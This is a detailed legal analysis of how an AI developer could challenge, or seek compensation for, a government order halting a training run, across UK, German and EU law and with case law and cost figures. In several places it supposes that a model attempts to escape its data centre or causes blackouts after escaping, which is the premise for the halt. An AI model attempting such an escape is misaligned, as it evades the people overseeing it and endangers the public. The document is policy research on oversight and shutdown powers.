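| Searching offices and homes | Lawful with a legal basis and safeguards | Quicker searches with fewer prior checks |
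| Monitoring employees' messages | Lawful with strict safeguards | Broader monitoring for a limited time |
| Punishing training that was legal at the time | Forbidden | Nothing |

A derogation would also give a government only limited extra power to detain people. In *Brannigan and McBride* (1993), the Strasbourg court accepted that British police could hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without bringing them before a judge, because of the emergency in Northern Ireland and the safeguards that remained. In *Aksoy* (1996), it rejected Turkey's detention of a man for at least 14 days without judicial supervision. A government might therefore be able to hold an engineer without a judge's approval for a few days while it secured the computers, but not for the whole 60 days of the halt.

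The government also could not use a derogation to keep the halt out of court. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkey dismissed many public employees by emergency decree. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), the Strasbourg court held that the derogation did not excuse the Turkish judges' failure to examine a dismissed man's arguments properly.

Governments can also use emergency powers beyond their original purpose. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* lists a case in which France used a state of emergency, declared after terrorist attacks in 2015, to impose home curfews on people suspected of violence at a climate summit. Employees who publicly opposed a halt might worry about similar treatment.

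A derogation needs more justification the longer it lasts. In *Baş v. Turkey* (2020), the Strasbourg court said that judges must apply the "strictly required" test more stringently as an emergency becomes less intense. Once the training run has stopped and officials have secured the model weights, the government would struggle to justify continued detention or surveillance, even if the halt itself remained reasonable.

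### What EU law offers instead

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has no clause like Article 15, so the Commission cannot suspend Charter rights in an emergency. It has to justify a halt under Article 52(1), the ordinary test for limits on Charter rights. A limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be proportionate, and either serve a general interest that the EU recognises or protect other people's rights.

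Germany would have two further arguments if it issued the order. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. But the Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020) that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The case concerned French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies store data about everyone's communications. The Court allowed such storage for a limited period if the state faced a serious threat that was "genuine and present or foreseeable", and required effective review by a court or independent body. A government worried about a future model could cite the word "foreseeable", although the threat would still have to be genuine.

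The second argument rests on Article 347 TFEU, which recognises that a state may have to take exceptional measures during war, serious international tension that threatens war, or serious internal disturbances that affect law and order. It requires member states to consult each other so that such measures do not disrupt the internal market. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* describes it as one of the few surviving safeguard clauses, which let a state depart from EU rules without giving the EU institutions any new powers. The Commission therefore could not rely on it to impose its own halt.

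Governments have rarely tested Article 347 in court. In February 1994 Greece cut off trade with what is now North Macedonia, relying on an earlier version of the article. The Commission used a special procedure to sue Greece directly in the Court of Justice. In June the Court refused to suspend the embargo, and the case ended without a judgment after Greece lifted the embargo in 1995.

Article 347 might help Germany answer the objection that only the Commission may enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If an escaped model had cut off electricity and caused disorder across the country, Germany could plausibly claim a serious internal disturbance. A forecast about an unfinished training run would almost certainly not be enough, because the clause refers to disturbances that affect law and order. Unlike Article 15, it also has no case law extending it to threats that have not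 yet materialised.

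## Challenging a halt in the United Kingdom

A developer halted in England would sue in the Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that reviews government decisions. Since the Charter no longer applies in Britain, the developer would rely on the Human Rights Act, the limits of whichever statute the minister had used, and common-law rules on fair procedure.

### What the High Court can review

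The developer normally writes to the government first and then asks a judge for permission to bring the claim. The judge refuses permission if the claim is unarguable. If the case goes ahead, the government owes the court a duty of candour, which means it must explain honestly how it reached the decision, including facts that hurt its defence. This would help a developer that did not know why the minister had picked its training run.

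At common law, judges can set aside a decision if the minister lacked the power to make it, followed an unfair procedure or acted irrationally. Irrationality is hard to prove. Judges review the decision more closely under the Human Rights Act, because they decide for themselves whether the halt was proportionate, although they give weight to the minister's view. The property right in the European Convention on Human Rights protects "every natural or legal person", so an American company can rely on it without a British subsidiary joining the case.

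A developer that wins its case may still not get the halt lifted. Since 2015 the High Court has normally had to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the legal error. The EU test is easier to meet, because the developer need only show that a hearing might have changed the result. Since 2022 British judges have also been able to delay the effect of a quashing order. A 14-day delay would cost the developer in the example order another €56 million.

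### Emergency regulations and Acts of Parliament

British judges can quash a minister's regulations but not an Act of Parliament, because ministers have only the powers that Parliament has given them. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 expressly treats emergency regulations as subordinate rather than primary legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act, even if they amend an Act of Parliament.

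A developer could also challenge whether emergency regulations meet the conditions in the 2004 Act. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur, and the need for regulations must be urgent. Existing law must be too slow, too uncertain or possibly too weak to deal with the emergency, and the regulations must be proportionate to it. They lapse seven days after the government lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

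The definition of an emergency covers a threat to national security only if it comes from war or terrorism. To halt a model that might escape by itself, the minister would therefore have to show that it threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as deaths or the loss of energy, communications or health services. The risk that a model might steal a company's data would hardly qualify.

If the court quashed the regulations, the government could ask Parliament for an Act instead. The Coronavirus Act 2020 became law six days after the government introduced it. Britain has no equivalent of the German rule against certain single-case laws, so an Act could name one developer. The developer could then win only a declaration of incompatibility, as the detainees did in *A and Others*, and the halt would continue.

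### The last-resort clause

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) is the nearest Britain has come to a dedicated shutdown power. Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the amendment, and Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs also signed it. Its new clause would have allowed regulations letting the minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they run. The minister would not have had this power until the government made the regulations.

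The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a computer network covered by the cyber-security rules has been compromised, that an AI system has caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". The clause defines that as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

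A training run is unlikely to meet these conditions. The AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services, and a model still in training usually is not. Something must also have gone wrong already, so a minister who only expected the finished model to be dangerous could not have used the clause.

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to report the order and the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. Unlike emergency regulations, the order would not lapse if Parliament failed to approve it.

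The clause also gives the High Court unusually wide powers, but they do not cover the shutdown order. The regulations would require data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Breaching these duties would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence or was about to, officials could close premises or turn systems off, and the operator could then apply to the High Court. The judges could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. An operator would therefore have a better remedy if officials closed its premises over a missed drill than if the minister ordered a shutdown because of a catastrophic risk.

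| | Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act | Shutdown order under new clause 12 | Enforcement powers under new clause 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Emergency that has occurred or is about to | Compromised network posing a catastrophic risk | Reasonable belief that someone has broken the operators' duties or is about to |
| Parliament | Must approve within seven days of laying | Receives a report within seven days | No separate report |
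| Route to court | Judicial review | Judicial review | Application to the High Court |
| Compensation from the court | Only in limited cases, for example under the Human Rights Act | The same | At the court's discretion |

After the Commons debate of 16 June 2026, the Bill went to the House of Lords without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then tabled a longer version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their version extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and added prison terms of up to two years. It also covered harm from any AI system "operating from data centres", which might include a model still in training.

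The Lords version contains a cross-referencing mistake. It requires the minister to tell operators about their right to go to the High Court when officials use the powers in subsection (6). But in this version subsection (6) sets out the prison terms, and the powers to close premises have moved to subsection (7). Judges can correct such an obvious mistake, but a halted company would have had to spend time arguing about it.

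### The government's refusal and its own amendment

*UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a last-resort power on 11 September. The Cabinet Office's reason was that the same models would remain available elsewhere.

A month later the government announced its own measures. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry.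 The powers to inspect companies and test their systems fall far short of a power to stop a model, but Smith objects that they would reach AI companies anywhere in the world.

By 24 November the Bill was back in the Commons, where MPs were considering the Lords' changes. This exchange between the Houses is the last stage before a bill becomes law. MPs rejected an amendment to one of the changes, Lords Amendment 33, by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Almost all the votes for it came from Conservatives.

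Without the last-resort clause, a minister might try to use the Bill's power to give national-security directions. As introduced, the Bill allowed a direction only if it was necessary for national security and proportionate. The maximum fine for ignoring one was £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For the group in the example order, 10% would be €3 billion, more than twelve times the cost of a 60-day halt. The power was designed to protect the networks of regulated operators, so a developer could object that a minister was using it to control what an operator's customers compute.

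A halted developer could cite the refusal in September, because a minister who later ordered a halt would have to explain what had changed. The refusal would not prove that the minister lacked the power. Governments often reject a new power because they think it unwise or unnecessary, and judges interpret the statutes that Parliament has passed.

### How far judges defer on national security

British judges have deferred heavily to ministers on security for decades. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the government wanted to deport Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani imam in Oldham whom it linked to an Islamist militant group. A specialist tribunal found the allegations unproven, but the House of Lords held that it had demanded too much proof. Claims about past events needed evidence, but the home secretary could judge the future danger from the whole picture and act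 as a precaution. Lord Hoffmann added, in a postscript about the attacks of 11 September, that voters should be able to remove the people who make decisions with such serious consequences.

*R (Begum) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021) would make it harder for a developer to propose safeguards instead of a halt. Shamima Begum had left London at 15 to join Islamic State in Syria, and the home secretary later took away her British citizenship. The Court of Appeal said she could return to fight her case, partly because the authorities could manage any risk by arresting her. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the lower court had substituted its own view of the risk for the home secretary's without supporting evidence. A judge who assumed that inspectors could keep a training run safe might make the same mistake. The developer would therefore have to prove that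 its safeguards work, preferably with evidence from the government's own experts.

Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, brought one of the rare successful challenges. In October 2009 the Treasury banned Britain's financial sector from dealing with it because it had allegedly served companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court ruled for the bank in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The judgment gave British courts their standard proportionality test, whose four parts largely match the tests used in Germany and Luxembourg. On its wording, though, a milder alternative need not work as well as the challenged measure, as long as it would not unacceptably compromise the aim. That should help a developer that proposes safeguards instead of a halt.

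The court held by five votes to four that the ban was arbitrary and disproportionate. Any Iranian bank with international business might pose the risk the Treasury described, and the Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat. The court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have heard the bank before imposing the ban. The government had imposed it through an order that Parliament approved. Ministers do not usually have to consult everyone affected by legislation, but this order was aimed at one company.

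That makes it a strong precedent for a developer. Emergency regulations that stopped one training run would also be legislation that is in substance an order against a single company. The developer could call them arbitrary if a competitor's similar run continued.

The Supreme Court has since shown that singling out a claimant is not always unlawful. In July 2025 it ruled on two cases about Britain's sanctions against Russia, *Shvidler* and *Dalston Projects*. The government had frozen the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, because of his links to the oligarch Roman Abramovich and to a company operating in Russia. In the other case, officials had detained a yacht in London that Dalston Projects owned. The majority accepted that judges must assess proportionality themselves but gave the government wide latitude. It reasoned that sanctions work through their combined effect,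 so ministers did not have to prove what each freeze achieved. A minister could make the same argument for stopping one of several dangerous training runs.

Lord Leggatt dissented in Shvidler's case. He thought the government had severely restricted a British citizen's freedom for weak reasons, and that judges should not defer to official claims that lack a proper basis in evidence. A halted developer would want to build on this dissent, but the High Court has to follow the majority.

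### A forced sale of a broadband company

*L1T FM Holdings* (2024) is a closer parallel to a halt, because the company had offered safeguards to avoid losing its business. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, bought the English broadband company Upp in January 2021. In December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp under the National Security and Investment Act. By then Britain had sanctioned some of LetterOne's founders, and ministers feared that Russia could exploit the group's control of a growing fibre network.

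LetterOne argued that the process had been unfair and that the government could have dealt with the risk by less drastic means. It also relied on its property rights. The High Court rejected the claim in November 2024, holding that the government had treated LetterOne fairly and was entitled to conclude that conditions short of a sale would not remove the risk. The ruling shows how *Begum* works in a commercial case, since the judge examined the alternatives but gave great weight to the government's opinion of them.

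A developer can distinguish its case from LetterOne's in two ways. Ministers had investigated Upp for months before making the order, whereas a minister who used emergency regulations might have spent only days on the decision. The fear about Upp also concerned what a hostile state might do, which the intelligence services know more about than any company, whereas engineers can test whether a model can leave a data centre. The government can reply that LetterOne lost Upp permanently, while the halt would last only 60 days.

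### Two pandemic cases

In *Dolan* (2020), the businessman Simon Dolan challenged England's first lockdown, which the health secretary had imposed under a public-health Act of 1984. He argued that the Act allowed measures against particular people or premises but not against the whole population, and that the government should have used the Civil Contingencies Act, which gives Parliament tighter control. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 1 December 2020, more than eight months after the lockdown began. It read the 1984 Act broadly and refused permission for the human-rights arguments, because the regulations had long since been replaced and the arguments were too weak. It considered the balance between health and the economy to be a political judgment for which ministers answer to Parliament.

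A Scottish judge reached the opposite result in a case about church closures. In January 2021 the Scottish government closed places of worship, and William Philip, a Glasgow minister, sued with 26 other church leaders. On 24 March, in *Philip v Scottish Ministers*, Lord Braid ruled that the closure violated freedom of religion. He accepted that it pursued an important aim and could reduce infections, but found that the government had not shown why limits on numbers, distancing and masks would no longer be enough. The government had also allowed some other indoor activities to continue.

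The two rulings differ partly because the Convention strongly protects worship, whereas judges readily accept restrictions on business property. But Philip also challenged a narrower decision than Dolan did, and the government had no good answer to a specific question about milder measures. A developer should likewise ask why this run had to stop completely when the minister could have sent inspectors or disconnected it from the internet.

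Philip won on 24 March, but the Scottish government had already planned to reopen churches on 26 March. In the example order, a win two days before the end would save €8 million out of €240 million.

### Getting a ruling in time

British courts can order ministers to suspend a measure while a case continues. The House of Lords confirmed in *M v Home Office* (1993) that judges may issue injunctions against ministers and hold them in contempt for disobeying. The judge asks whether the claim raises a serious issue, and then whether granting or refusing the order would do less harm if that decision turned out to be wrong. Under *Factortame* (1990), a court should not normally stop the government from enforcing an apparently valid law unless the challenge looks strong enough to justify that exceptional step.

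Spanish fishing companies met that standard in *Factortame*, after the Court of Justice had ruled that British judges must be able to suspend an Act that might breach EU law. The courts were more cautious during the pandemic. In May 2020 a High Court judge refused to let a mosque in Bradford hold Friday prayers during Ramadan, although the restriction affected religious freedom. A developer that had only lost money would find it even harder to have a halt suspended. The court would also normally require the developer to promise to pay for any loss the injunction caused if the developer later lost the case. If an escaped model caused a national blackout, no company could pay for the damage, so the promise would offer little protection.

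The developer should probably focus on getting a fast final judgment. In 2019, 27 days after Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament was ordered, the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful, although the case went through a lower court first. A challenge to a halt would take longer than that purely legal dispute because the parties would need technical evidence. Still, Britain is the only one of the example's three jurisdictions where a full judgment before day 60 is realistic.

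### Closed hearings

If the minister relies on secret evidence, the government can ask for a closed material procedure under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The judge can allow this only if satisfied that disclosure would damage national security and that a closed procedure is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. The developer and its lawyers must then leave the courtroom while the judge examines the secret material.

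A special advocate, a security-cleared barrister appointed by the Attorney General, represents the developer's interests in the closed hearing. The advocate can question witnesses and argue that the government should disclose more. But after reading the closed material, the advocate may not discuss the case with the developer without permission, and so cannot ask its engineers whether a test result makes sense, which is a serious handicap in an AI case. The developer should give the advocate a list of likely technical errors beforehand and ask the court to admit an independent expert with security clearance.

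In some cases the government must reveal at least the substance of its allegations, so that the other side can answer them. The House of Lords required this in 2009 for suspects under control orders, which restricted where they could live and whom they could meet. In 2015 the Court of Appeal applied the same minimum to Bank Mellat's challenge to later financial restrictions. A developer could reasonably argue that it should be told which ability or incident prompted the halt, even if the government kept the details of the attack secret.

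Secret evidence doesn't always add much. In 2013 the Supreme Court held the first closed hearing in its history, in Bank Mellat's case, because the Treasury wanted it to read a secret High Court judgment. The judges said afterwards that it had made no difference to their reasoning.

### The UK variant of the example order

In the British version of the example, each of the two 30-day sets of emergency regulations costs the developer €120 million. If Parliament refused to approve the first set and it lapsed on day 7, the developer would lose €28 million, less than it would lose if it won in court. But the Labour government had a large majority in 2026 and could normally expect to win such a vote in the Commons.

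The developer should file its claim in the first days and ask for a hearing within three or four weeks. A judgment on day 28 that quashed only the first set would save the developer two days, or €8 million, while one that quashed both sets would save 32 days, or €128 million. The developer should therefore ask in advance to extend its claim to the second set.

The developer would argue differently against each set. Against the first, it would say that no emergency was about to occur, that the minister had not heard its case, and that competitors were still training similar models. The minister could answer with tests by the AI Security Institute, which, according to Narayan, employs more than 100 technical specialists. Few other European governments could produce evidence of that quality so quickly. As in Germany, a documented escape attempt would probably decide the case for the authority.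 If the minister had only a general warning about AI, the developer could win without a human rights argument, because a distant or speculative danger is not an emergency that is "about to occur" under the 2004 Act.

The second set of emergency regulations would be easier to challenge, like any renewal, because the minister could no longer argue that there was too little time. The condition that existing law must be inadequate might still be met, but the government would have had 30 days to ask Parliament for a proper power, five times as long as Parliament took to pass the Coronavirus Act. A judge would want to know why the government was still relying on emergency regulations.

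## Compensation when a halt was lawful

A developer that fails to overturn a halt may still be able to claim compensation. Several European legal systems make the state pay for some losses it causes lawfully, on the principle that one person should not bear the whole cost of a measure that benefits everyone. Courts apply this principle sparingly. Businesses that had to close during the pandemic mostly lost such claims, whereas German energy companies obtained about €2.4 billion for the early end of nuclear power.

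### Special sacrifice and unequal burdens

In Germany, compensation for lawful state measures goes back to the Prussian legal code of 1794, which granted it to anyone who had to give up special rights for the common good. Under the modern doctrine of special sacrifice, claimants must show that a lawful measure burdened them more than others and beyond what an owner ordinarily has to tolerate.

The police laws of the Länder apply the same idea to dangers. They distinguish between a disturber, who causes a danger or owns the thing it comes from, and a bystander. Officials can make a disturber remove the danger at the disturber's expense. They may call on a bystander only if they cannot avert the danger in another way, and the bystander can then generally claim compensation. If firefighters dig a trench across a farmer's field to stop a forest fire, the farmer can claim for the lost crop, but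 the neighbour whose bonfire started the fire cannot claim anything.

Since 1992 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has let people who looked dangerous when officials acted but later proved harmless claim compensation on the same basis as bystanders, unless they were responsible for the suspicion. A developer whose halted model later passed every test might be in this position.

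French law can require the state to compensate for lawful acts, on the principle that public burdens should be shared equally. In 1934 France banned cream substitutes to protect its dairy farmers, and the company La Fleurette had to stop making a harmless one. In 1938 the Conseil d'État held that parliament had not meant the company to bear this burden alone, and ordered the state to compensate it. The court had already applied the principle to a lawful administrative decision in *Couitéas* (1923). The loss must be serious and must fall on only a few people. A halted developer could easily meet the second requirement. But in *Ax'ion* (2005), a case about grain silos, the Conseil d'État added that the loss must exceed the normal hazards of the business. A government could argue that safety orders are a normal hazard of training frontier models.

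A developer would be less likely to win compensation for a lawful halt by the Commission. In *FIAMM* (C-120/06 P, 2008), two Italian manufacturers sought compensation for extra American customs duties imposed because the EU's banana rules broke world trade law. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not make the EU liable for lawful legislative conduct. A halt would be an individual decision rather than legislation, so the ruling does not quite exclude a claim, but the developer would be asking the EU courts to set a new precedent.

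British law briefly went further. In 1942 British forces destroyed Burmah Oil's installations to keep them from the advancing Japanese army, and in 1964 the House of Lords held that the government had to compensate the company. Parliament retroactively reversed the ruling the next year. The Civil Contingencies Act now allows emergency regulations to provide for confiscating or destroying property "with or without compensation".

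### Two German lockdown rulings

In March 2020 Brandenburg closed restaurants to customers and barred hotels from accommodating tourists. The owner of one hotel and restaurant closed his business to the public from 23 March to 7 April, though he still sold takeaway food. Nobody had caught COVID-19 on his premises. He received €60,000 in emergency aid and sued the state for €27,017.28 in lost earnings, running costs and social-security contributions.

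Germany's infection-protection law compensates people who carry a disease, or may have caught it, if the authorities forbid them to work. The claimant argued that a healthy owner should not be worse off than someone who had brought the virus into a business. In *Urteil III ZR 79/21* (2022), the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) replied that parliament had meant these payments to save individuals from hardship when officials singled them out. Lawmakers had considered epidemics as early as 1961 and had still provided nothing for general closures. In March 2020 parliament added only a payment for parents who could not work because schools and nurseries had closed.

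The judges concluded that parliament had deliberately limited compensation to a few cases. The infection-protection law therefore also blocked the owner's claim as a bystander under Brandenburg's general law on public order. The judges doubted that he would have qualified anyway, because Brandenburg had not singled him out.

He had also claimed under a judge-made doctrine, based on the idea of special sacrifice, that covers the harmful side effects of lawful measures. The court had applied it only to individual cases, such as particular administrative orders or road plans. In 1987 it had refused to apply the doctrine to forest owners whose trees were dying from air pollution. The judges held that only parliament, which controls the budget, could decide to compensate damage on such a scale. They added that the prospect of large payments might make officials hesitate to fight an epidemic.

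The second case came from Baden-Württemberg, which at first let hairdressers stay open but within days ordered them to close. One hairdresser, who had to close from 23 March to 4 May 2020, sued for €8,000. In *Urteil III ZR 41/22* (2023), the Bundesgerichtshof accepted that the closure interfered with her property in her business, but found it proportionate. It held that the constitution did not oblige parliament to compensate her, since six weeks was within the risk a business owner has to bear. Because the pandemic had burdened almost everyone, the court reasoned, such a duty could arise only for people hit significantly harder than others who had also suffered badly.

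State aid affected the reasoning in both cases. In the Brandenburg ruling, the judges treated aid programmes as the proper way to share the burden of a pandemic, and left their design to parliament and the government. In the hairdresser's case, they also used aid to justify the closure itself, saying it had decisively reduced the weight of the interference. Baden-Württemberg had approved 245,000 emergency grants worth €2.1 billion. The hairdresser had received €9,000, more than she was suing for. She had to repay it, but the judges still counted it against her because it had kept her business solvent during the closure.

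### What other countries promised and paid

Spanish law requires the state to compensate harm even when its services function normally, except in cases of force majeure or when the injured person has a legal duty to bear the loss. *El Tribunal Supremo restringe la responsabilidad del Estado legislador por los daños* (Lozano Cutanda, 2023) describes the Supreme Court's rejection of the first COVID claim on 31 October 2023. *El Supremo rechaza la responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por las restricciones* (Lara, 2023) reports that the court found the measures necessary, adequate and proportionate to the seriousness of the situation, and did not regard the claimant's losses as unlawful harm. This reasoning leaves little room for no-fault liability. If people must bear losses from any proportionate measure, a developer whose challenge failed because the court found the halt proportionate would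 normally lose its compensation claim too.

Austria's Epidemic Act of 1950 gave the owners of closed businesses a right to compensation for lost earnings. In March 2020 parliament passed a separate COVID law that allowed closures without this right. The Constitutional Court upheld this law in July. It reasoned that the closures were part of a package that included extensive aid, and that the 1950 Act was designed for closing individual businesses, not for shutting most of the economy. A developer could use this distinction, because a halt order closes an individual operation.

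The Czech Crisis Management Act requires the state to compensate for damage caused even by lawful measures, unless it proves that the claimants caused the damage themselves. Claimants must apply within six months of learning of the damage. A business that closed during the pandemic had to separate the loss caused by the government's measure from the loss caused by customers staying at home. Against a halted developer, the state would instead argue that the company had caused its own loss by building a dangerous model.

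Denmark paid the most, although its order was unlawful at first. In November 2020 the government ordered farmers to kill all their mink, about 15 million animals, after a mutated coronavirus had spread from mink to people. It then admitted that it had no legal power over healthy herds outside the infected areas. Parliament passed a law allowing the cull in December, and a month later the main parties agreed on compensation of about 16 to 19 billion kroner (€2.1 to €2.5 billion), which covered future business as well as the animals. Farmers with infected herds also received money, so a government may decide to pay people even when their property is the source of the danger. But most of the compensation came from a political agreement, and a developer could not count on similar sympathy.

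### The nuclear phase-out

In 2002, a German law capped how much more electricity each nuclear reactor could produce. Companies could transfer these allowances between reactors, and each reactor would close when it had used up its allowance. In late 2010, a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In summer 2011, after the Fukushima accident, parliament cancelled the extension and set a fixed closing date for each reactor. E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

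According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), most of the phase-out was constitutional. It was not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else acquired the companies' property. But the judges held that a restriction which takes away a particular property interest may still be disproportionate unless the state offers something in return. They treated the companies' losses differently:

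| Loss | Did the state owe anything? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra electricity volumes granted in 2010 | No | The companies had not earned them and had held them for only months |
| Volumes from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use | Yes: money, longer operation or another settlement | The volumes were part of a deal on which the companies could rely, and their competitors could use theirs |
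| Investments made because of the 2010 extension | Yes | The state had encouraged them |

The lost electricity volumes from 2002 totalled 81,000 to 88,000 gigawatt-hours, about eight and a half years' output of one reactor. Protection covered investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium.

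The judges gave parliament wide discretion over the phase-out itself, though it still had to pay for some of the consequences. Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but parliament could respond to the public's lower tolerance of a high-risk technology.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, which Vattenfall's companies also challenged. The Bundesverfassungsgericht explained in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the law had never entered into force. Parliament had made it conditional on the European Commission either approving it under state aid rules or issuing a binding confirmation that approval was unnecessary, but the Commission's competition department had sent only a non-binding letter. Even if the law had taken effect, it would have been inadequate because it required the companies to try to sell their unused volumes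 on reasonable terms without letting them know in advance which terms they had to accept.

The government then negotiated, and in March 2021 it agreed to pay about €2.428 billion, according to the Bundesregierung's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) valued the lost electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. For RWE's 25.9 million megawatt-hours this came to €860 million, and RWE (2021) expected about €20 million more for wasted investments.

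In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits. According to Nuclear Engineering International, these included an arbitration in Washington under the Energy Charter Treaty. IISD's *European Energy Disputes Update* (2021) puts Vattenfall's claim in that case at €4.7 billion. The arbitration may have raised the price of the settlement, but RWE got the same rate per megawatt-hour without an arbitration, so the 2016 judgment probably mattered more.

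The settlement was still only roughly 13% of what the companies had reportedly claimed. In 2016 a newspaper put their claims at about €19 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire.

### Bystander or source of the danger

The example order differs from a lockdown in ways that help the developer. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the lockdown claims largely because the closures affected an unlimited number of businesses. An order against one training run is the kind of individual measure for which the court has awarded compensation. Germany also has no AI statute with a closed list of payments that could block a claim under general police law. If a competitor could continue a similar run, the developer could also compare itself with RWE and Vattenfall, which lost electricity volumes while their competitors could use theirs.

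The judges in the Brandenburg case also explained why the infection-protection law compensates bystanders for measures that prevent an outbreak, but not for those that fight an existing one. They reasoned that owners deserve more protection while a danger is only possible. A halt before any model has escaped looks more like prevention, which favours compensation. But the same provision excludes owners whose objects are contaminated or suspected of contamination, and an authority would argue that a suspicious model should be treated similarly.

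The main weakness of the developer's claim is that the developer built the model and chose to train it. The restaurant owner and the hairdresser received no compensation even though they had done nothing to spread the virus. In the nuclear judgment, the constitutional judges said that the owner's responsibility for the danger is particularly important in deciding whether the state must pay. A court would therefore probably treat the developer as a disturber if the halt was based on its model's behaviour, even if the developer had broken no rule.

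The answer could change with the reason for the halt. If the authority stopped the run because a competitor's model had escaped and officials needed the developer's computers to fight it, the developer would be a bystander. Its claim would be weaker but still arguable if the authority had halted every large run in the Land after one company's accident, before anyone had examined the others. The authority could then cite the lockdown rulings again, because the burden would no longer fall on one company.

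The nuclear case also fits a pause less well than a permanent ban. RWE and Vattenfall permanently lost the chance to produce some of their electricity, whereas a halted developer can resume from its saved weights. An indefinite ban would make the developer's position more like that of the energy companies, especially if the government had recently persuaded it to build the data centre. General enthusiasm for AI would not be enough to create a protected expectation. In the nuclear judgment, even a coalition agreement and a government bill did not do so, and the expectation began only when parliament voted.

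### Three possible awards

The amount depends mainly on how the court classifies the developer. The table covers a case in which the German order was lawful and the developer can prove its costs of €4 million a day.

| Assumption | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| The model was dangerous, so the developer is a disturber | No claim | €0 |
| The halt was a special sacrifice, but the developer must bear the first six weeks itself | 18 days × €4 million | €72 million |
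| The model proved harmless, and the developer was not responsible for the suspicion | 60 days × €4 million, less €1 million a day from renting out the idle computers | €180 million |

If the authority had documented evidence of an escape attempt, the first assumption is by far the most likely. It would probably also apply if an earlier version had tried to escape but the current one proved harmless, because the developer would have given officials good reason for suspicion.

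The six weeks in the second assumption come from the hairdresser's case. No rule fixes that period, and the judges accepted it in a crisis that had burdened the whole country, so a court might choose a shorter one for a company that suffered alone. A renewal would quickly raise the award, to €312 million after 120 days, because the developer would already have borne its six-week share. However, the doctrine fits accidental side effects better than a loss that the authority intended. A group with a turnover of €30 billion would also struggle to show that €240 million was more than it could reasonably bear, though a start-up close to insolvency would have a much better argument.

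The third assumption is the developer's best realistic case. It depends on independent test results and proof that the developer answered the authority's questions promptly, and the developer should start collecting both on the first day. It should also try to find another use for the computers, since a court would probably deduct income the developer could easily have earned. The court would more readily compensate the developer for idle machines and staff than for the profits expected from the finished model.

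The developer must also have challenged the halt. In the nuclear judgment, the constitutional judges held that an owner may not accept a disproportionate restriction and seek compensation instead. A developer that complied for 60 days without challenging the halt and then claimed compensation would risk losing its claim, even if it had held back to stay on good terms with the government.

### What a compensation scheme would change

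If the German parliament created a dedicated power to halt AI development, it could attach a compensation scheme. The scheme would matter mostly in the final balancing stage of the proportionality review. According to the nuclear judgment, compensation can save a restriction that would otherwise burden an owner too heavily, but only if the public interest justifies the restriction in the first place. Parliament also has to consider exemptions and transitional rules before compensation. Compensation therefore could not make a halt lawful if the authority had no evidence of danger or ignored a milder measure that would have worked equally well.

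The scheme would also weaken the developer's case for suspending the halt. In Luxembourg, a firm promise to compensate the developer for its loss would remove most of the remaining argument for urgency. A German judge would still count the interruption as a burden, but a smaller one. The start-up would gain the most if the scheme paid monthly advances that kept it solvent.

Compensation would change the incentives of both the authority and the developer. An authority that had to pay €4 million a day would have a strong reason to test the model quickly and to accept inspectors if they were good enough. It might also hesitate to order a necessary halt, as the Federal Court of Justice feared in the case of epidemics. A developer that expected full compensation would have less reason to avoid dangerous runs. Parliament could reduce this problem by having the state pay compensation as an advance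 and reclaim it in full if independent testers confirmed the danger. If the developer bore its own losses for the first two weeks and the scheme covered the remaining 46 days, the state would advance €184 million in the example order.

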